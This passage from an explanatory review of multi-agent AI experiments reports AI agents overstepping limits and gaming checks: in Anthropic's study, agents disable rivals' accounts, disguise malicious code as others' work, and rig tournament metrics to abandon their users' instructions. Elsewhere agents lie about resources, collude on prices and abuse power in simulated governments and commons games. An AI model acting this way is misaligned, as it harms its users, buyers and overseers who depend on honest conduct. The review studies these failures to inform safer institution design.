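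The agents did little to protect themselves from the dishonest host. Complaints from the agents of A and B rose from 3 on the first day to 24 on the second, although the researchers had expected them to stop reporting crimes once their reports went nowhere. The researchers had also thought they might retaliate, but they attempted 5 crimes against C's agents, compared with 6 under the honest host, and nobody proposed removing any of C's agents from the town. One possible reason is that the agents read in their prompts throughout that reported crimes were proven from the record, which was false in these runs. Two simulated days may also have been too short for them to work out what was happening. Still, a designer shouldn't count on agents to notice a corrupt enforcer and replace it.

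All four studies used one model, with three to five runs per setting, and one agent committed most of the crime. The blocking result should carry over to other models, because a refused action has no effect whichever model attempts it. The findings about punishment and trust in the host may not carry over, because they depend on how agents behave.

### Do AI agents abuse power without being told to?

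The researchers scripted the host's cheating in the fourth study, so that study can't show whether an AI enforcer would cheat on its own. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta and Kumaraguru, 2026) looked for abuse in simulated governments whose agents played institutions such as a treasury, a parliament and a central bank. Another model searched the transcripts for bribery, fraud, favouritism and similar conduct. It found at least one case in 75% of GPT-5-mini's runs under a centralised government, 42% under one with separate branches and 30% under one with an elected legislature and a formal role for labour groups. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 10%, 60% and 0% respectively.

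Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government usually matters more than the choice of model. Their results support this only partly. Claude did worst under separation of powers, which ought to restrain it, and one small Qwen model was corrupt in every run under every system. Most settings had only about ten runs. The governments also differed in size and economic system, so it isn't clear which differences in structure mattered.

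A simpler experiment gives one agent more power over a commons. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, adapted a laboratory game that Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, designed for people. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Ordinary members can each take up to $30 a round, and whatever remains doubles, up to $120. In each round, an agent earns

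(amount it takes) / 3 + (amount left in the pool) / 4.

Borah compared four arrangements. In the first, all the agents had equal power. In the second, a "boss" saw what the others had taken and then took its own share, with the same $30 limit as theirs. In the third, a "king" also moved last but could take everything that was left. In the fourth, the king also told the others how much was in the pool before they chose, and it could lie. The table averages Borah's published results for eleven models, each with five runs per arrangement.

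| Arrangement | Runs lasting all 12 rounds | Average rounds survived | Group's total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal power | 95% | 11.7 | $894 |
| Boss with a $30 limit | 65% | 9.5 | $712 |
| King with no limit | 27% | 5.0 | $340 |
| King that can also lie | 13% | 3.7 | $249 |

Greed alone can't explain why so many kings emptied the pool. Suppose the other three agents take $12 each, leaving $84. A king that takes all of it earns $28 and then nothing more. If it takes only $24, it earns $23, the pool refills, and it can do the same next round. Over twelve rounds, the king would earn about ten times as much this way. The other agents lose even more, since each earns $19 a round under the restrained king but only $4 in total under the greedy one.

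Kings running GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash took little enough for the pool to last in every run without lying. Those running Mistral Large 3 and Gemma 3 27B took everything in the first round. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions of a separate test, but as king it took 96% of what the others left. As in GovSim, agents that could calculate a sustainable catch often didn't act on it. The words "king" and "peasant" didn't cause this behavior, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini behaved much the same when Borah replaced those words with neutral labels.

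Across six models, kings that could lie about the size of the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds, mostly understating it so that the others would take less. The instructions said that the announcement didn't have to be true, which may have encouraged this. Lying didn't significantly shorten the life of the pool compared with having an honest king, but it made earnings more unequal. In the most extreme case, Grok 4.1's kings took the entire $120 in the first round of every run, and the other agents got nothing.

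The boss differs from the king only in having a $30 limit, so comparing them shows what a cap on a powerful agent can do. In the six models that Borah analysed most closely, the pool lasted 8.2 rounds on average with a boss and 4.5 with a king. For GPT-5, it lasted all twelve rounds with a boss and fewer than four with a king. The cap limits what the boss can take rather than penalising the boss, though Borah likens it to Ostrom's graduated sanctions.

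The cap was also too loose to guarantee survival, because four agents taking $30 each would empty the pool in one round. A limit of $15 each would have kept it full even if every agent took the maximum. But a king that ran the software could raise its own limit. Other members would therefore need the power to refuse its withdrawals, as the organisations in the fourth study could refuse each other's actions.

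## What happens when agents run their own societies and markets?

Some groups of AI agents stay peaceful for two weeks under laws that nobody enforces, while others die out within days. In markets, the danger is often too much cooperation, because sellers that stop competing can overcharge customers.

### A town without enforcement

Most of the games so far give agents only a few moves. *Emergence World* put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days, with more than 40 places to visit and more than 120 actions to choose from. Agents could report a crime at the police station, but reports had no effect. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin later rebuilt the town with enforcement.

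Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits. Agents start with 3 credits and earn more by presenting their work to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. They can also give credits away or steal them. A proposal becomes law if 70% of all agents support it, and it can change the constitution or remove an agent. Agents also need influence, which runs down over time. The prompt calls violence a crime, but it also lists punching and intimidation among the ways to restore influence.

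Emergence AI, which built the town, ran four versions, each on a different model, and a fifth on a mixture of all four. The table combines survival and voting results with the crime totals in the company's post on *Emergence World*.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | Agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour |
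| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | Agents kept voting, but crime rose until the end |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 | All the agents died within about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | Agents never voted, and all died within seven days |
| All four | 3 of 10 | 352 | Agents voted more than in any other town, often against |

These figures come from a single run of each version. Emergence AI ran each version several times and reports that the broad pattern held, but in the rebuilt town, runs with identical rules varied widely, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The company also chose cheaper models, so the results don't show how the developers' best models compare.

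Crime and collapse were separate problems. An agent in this town can die only by running out of energy or by losing a vote on its removal. Gemini's agents committed the most crimes and all survived, while GPT-5-mini's agents committed almost none and died because they neglected to keep up their energy. As in GovSim, a group can fail through poor planning even if no one behaves selfishly.

Laws had little effect where no mechanism applied them. Gemini's agents added 12 articles to their constitution while crime kept rising. Claude's agents added 32 and committed no crimes, but they might have behaved the same way without a constitution. Their near-unanimous votes suggest they seldom examined proposals critically.

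The all-Claude town was less honest than its crime record suggests. Emergence AI checked agents' claims against the record of credits and confirmed 18 messages in which Claude agents claimed to be short of credits while holding unspent ones. That was more confirmed deception than in any other town, although a lie sent to five agents counted five times and Grok's agents had only four days to lie. Such begging resembles free-riding, and a rule that blocked theft would not have prevented it. The town's software could have made the lie pointless by displaying every agent's balance.

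### What changed in the mixed town

The mixed town had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. The next table shows the share of each model's actions that broke the rules in the mixed town and in the town with only that model.

| Model | Single-model town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
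| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

Emergence AI attributes these changes to "normative drift", in which agents take on the habits of those around them. The large drop for Grok has other possible explanations. In the all-Grok town, crimes often came in chains of revenge, starting on the first day when one agent punched another and the victim hit back at once. The mixed town had only three Grok agents among its ten, and they would set off fewer such chains. Grok also filled only three of the ten roles there, so some of the difference may come from the roles.

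The rise for Claude comes from one agent, Kade. It broke no rules in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent called Flora burned down Kade's home twice and the public library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora once and stole credits from it twice, its only violations in 4,122 actions. The company's post describes this as a safe agent learning unsafe norms from its peers. It looks at least as much like peer punishment, since Kade targeted only the offender and the police did nothing. Kade's actions did not stop Flora, which burned 12 buildings two days later.

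Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in Emergence AI's breakdown by agent, which covers fewer incidents than its overall crime count. The third Gemini agent, Anchor, had the same conflict-seeking profile as in the rebuilt town, where it ran on Grok and committed most of the crimes. Here, only 0.6% of its actions broke the rules, compared with 7.8% of Flora's. A designer could not have predicted which agent would cause trouble from the model alone or the instructions alone.

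Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off. Emergence AI suggests the agents may have developed some restraint, but according to its post, crime levelled off when seven of them died, and their deaths are a simpler explanation.

The agents could have voted out a persistent offender, because removal was one of the few decisions with real force. In one town, Mira even cast the deciding vote for its own removal, whereas agents in Rehm's fishery strongly resisted laws that would remove them. But removal needed votes from 70% of the ten agents, so any four could block it by withholding theirs. Flora could therefore keep burning buildings as long as three other agents sided with it or didn't vote.

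### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Agents can do serious damage without any tendency toward conflict if their users want incompatible things. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of one model each had instructions to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. None had information about the others at first. Each model did 120 runs of up to four hours each.

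Every model tested soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. With the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking out the others or never reached a settlement. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

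That figure describes only how the runs ended. In some of them, a Mythos agent locked out its rivals before restoring their access. More capable agents can take control faster, so a late truce may come after considerable harm. In many runs that ended peacefully, though, the agents removed their malicious code, apologised and asked a human to decide.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents invented their own institution. They agreed to hold a tournament comparing the performance of the different versions, and to use the winner's language for the whole project. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, expected to win. It looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other agents stopped following their users' instructions.

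A tournament is better than sabotage, and the losers kept to the agreement. But an agent that helps write the rules can write them in its own favour, much as the proposer of a contract can claim all the gains. The users also had not agreed to the contest. Someone who wanted TypeScript because their staff could maintain it would have lost on criteria they didn't care about. Owners could avoid this by choosing the criteria before their agents start work. Limiting the agents' control over the shared machine would also help, since they could sabotage each other only because they were able to lock accounts and stop programs.

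### When every agent has the same idea

Anthropic also studied agents that were not in conflict but behaved too much alike. One experiment closely resembles the overloaded online service from the first section. Agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Many wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

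Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum to agree on good practice, but notes that this approach depends on the agents' instructions and on how willing the model is to collaborate. A server could limit each owner to one request per second, and that limit would not depend on the agents' instructions or willingness to collaborate.

Newer models handled shared work better, though not always by cooperating more. In groups of 80 building a computer game, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each proposed around 900 changes to the code, but few made it into the finished program because they often clashed. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes mainly by each keeping to their own files. This prevents conflict by dividing the shared resource, as the walled rooms in Harvest do. Only agents running Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

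Voting can restrain a greedy minority, but it can also overrule the one member that knows the stock is about to collapse. In another test, groups of four agents discussed a decision, such as whom to hire, and then voted between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to single members favoured the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

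### When cooperation harms buyers

Sellers face a social dilemma because each gains by undercutting the others, yet all earn more if none of them does. But buyers are better off when the sellers fail to cooperate.

AI sellers often cooperate. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete on price, each told to maximise its own profit. When they could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not talk at all, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Banning private messages would therefore not be enough to keep such a market competitive.

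In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of preventing collusion. In their market, two firms choose how much of each of two products to make, and each product's price falls as more of it goes on sale. Suppose each product's price is 100 minus half the total quantity of it on sale. Suppose also that firm A can make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and that firm B's costs are the reverse.

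If the firms compete, each sells about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. The price is about 63, and each firm earns 1,444 a round. If they collude by dividing the market, each sells 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other. The price rises to 70, and each earns 1,800 a round, which is 356 more than under competition.

The researchers compared a market with no rules, one where each firm's prompt contained a written constitution forbidding collusion, and one with a public regulator. The regulator was a program that checked each round's sales for signs of collusion. It could warn a firm, then fine it 35%, 75% and finally 100% of a round's profit, and then temporarily suspend it from the market. Firms could work their way back to good standing. Every round, both firms saw a notice about their status and how to improve it.

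In the example, even the lowest fine would take 630 of a colluding firm's 1,800, leaving it with less than it would earn by competing. The fine deters collusion if the regulator imposes it in more than about 56% of the rounds in which the firms collude.

The researchers tested each set of rules in 90 runs, with three models playing against themselves and each other. They scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

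| Rules | Average score | Runs with strong or severe collusion | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 71% | 50% |
| Written constitution | 3.02 | 69% | 44% |
| Public regulator | 1.82 | 24% | 6% |

The constitution made almost no difference to collusion overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more when they had it. The regulator reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. Different models colluded about as much with each other as with copies of themselves, so a mixed population did not protect buyers.

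The regulator had to punish firms as well as threaten them. It imposed 427 fines, nearly five per run, but only 12 suspensions. Its notices may also have helped by telling firms how to comply, but the experiment doesn't separate that effect from that of the fines.

It is less certain that buyers benefited, because the score measures how far the firms divided the products between them, not what buyers paid. In the 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues that this one repeats, firms often settled on making about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. That puts 85 units of each product on sale at a price of 57.50, which is lower than the competitive price in the example. The regulator also looked for the same kinds of division that the researchers used to score collusion, so firms could satisfy it by splitting production more evenly without lowering prices. A regulator meant to protect buyers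 should also watch prices.

### Trading through unequal agents

A market can also treat people unequally even when nobody colludes or breaks a rule. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, had Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them and could not step in during the bargaining. Unlike the traders in the 18-agent market described earlier, these agents handled real goods. They agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

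Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and honoured the deals from only one. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, and the median price in the market was $12. One broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

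People with the weaker agent, Haiku, mostly didn't notice that they got worse deals. They rated the fairness of their deals 4.06 on average, where 4 meant fair, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so users could not make up for a weaker model with tougher instructions. A court or complaints system would do little for these users, because people rarely complain about a loss they can't see. A platform could help by showing users what similar items have sold for.

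These studies provide little evidence of how institutions work among agents in real use. None tests reputation, sanctions or votes on a commercial platform. *Project Deal* compared models rather than rules, and its traders were colleagues with little reason to cheat each other. Anthropic describes agents as entering the market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect a large agent economy to arise without anyone planning it and to be closely tied to the human one. They discuss auctions, among other designs, as a way to share resources fairly. Some auctions could reduce the advantage of stronger bargainers. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism described earlier, for example, an agent gains nothing from skill at haggling.

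But an agent can bid well only if it knows what an item is worth to its user. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees after a five-minute chat about their tastes. When Anthropic asked the agents to rank ten books, they ordered a pair the same way as their user 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented, which an auction would not fix.
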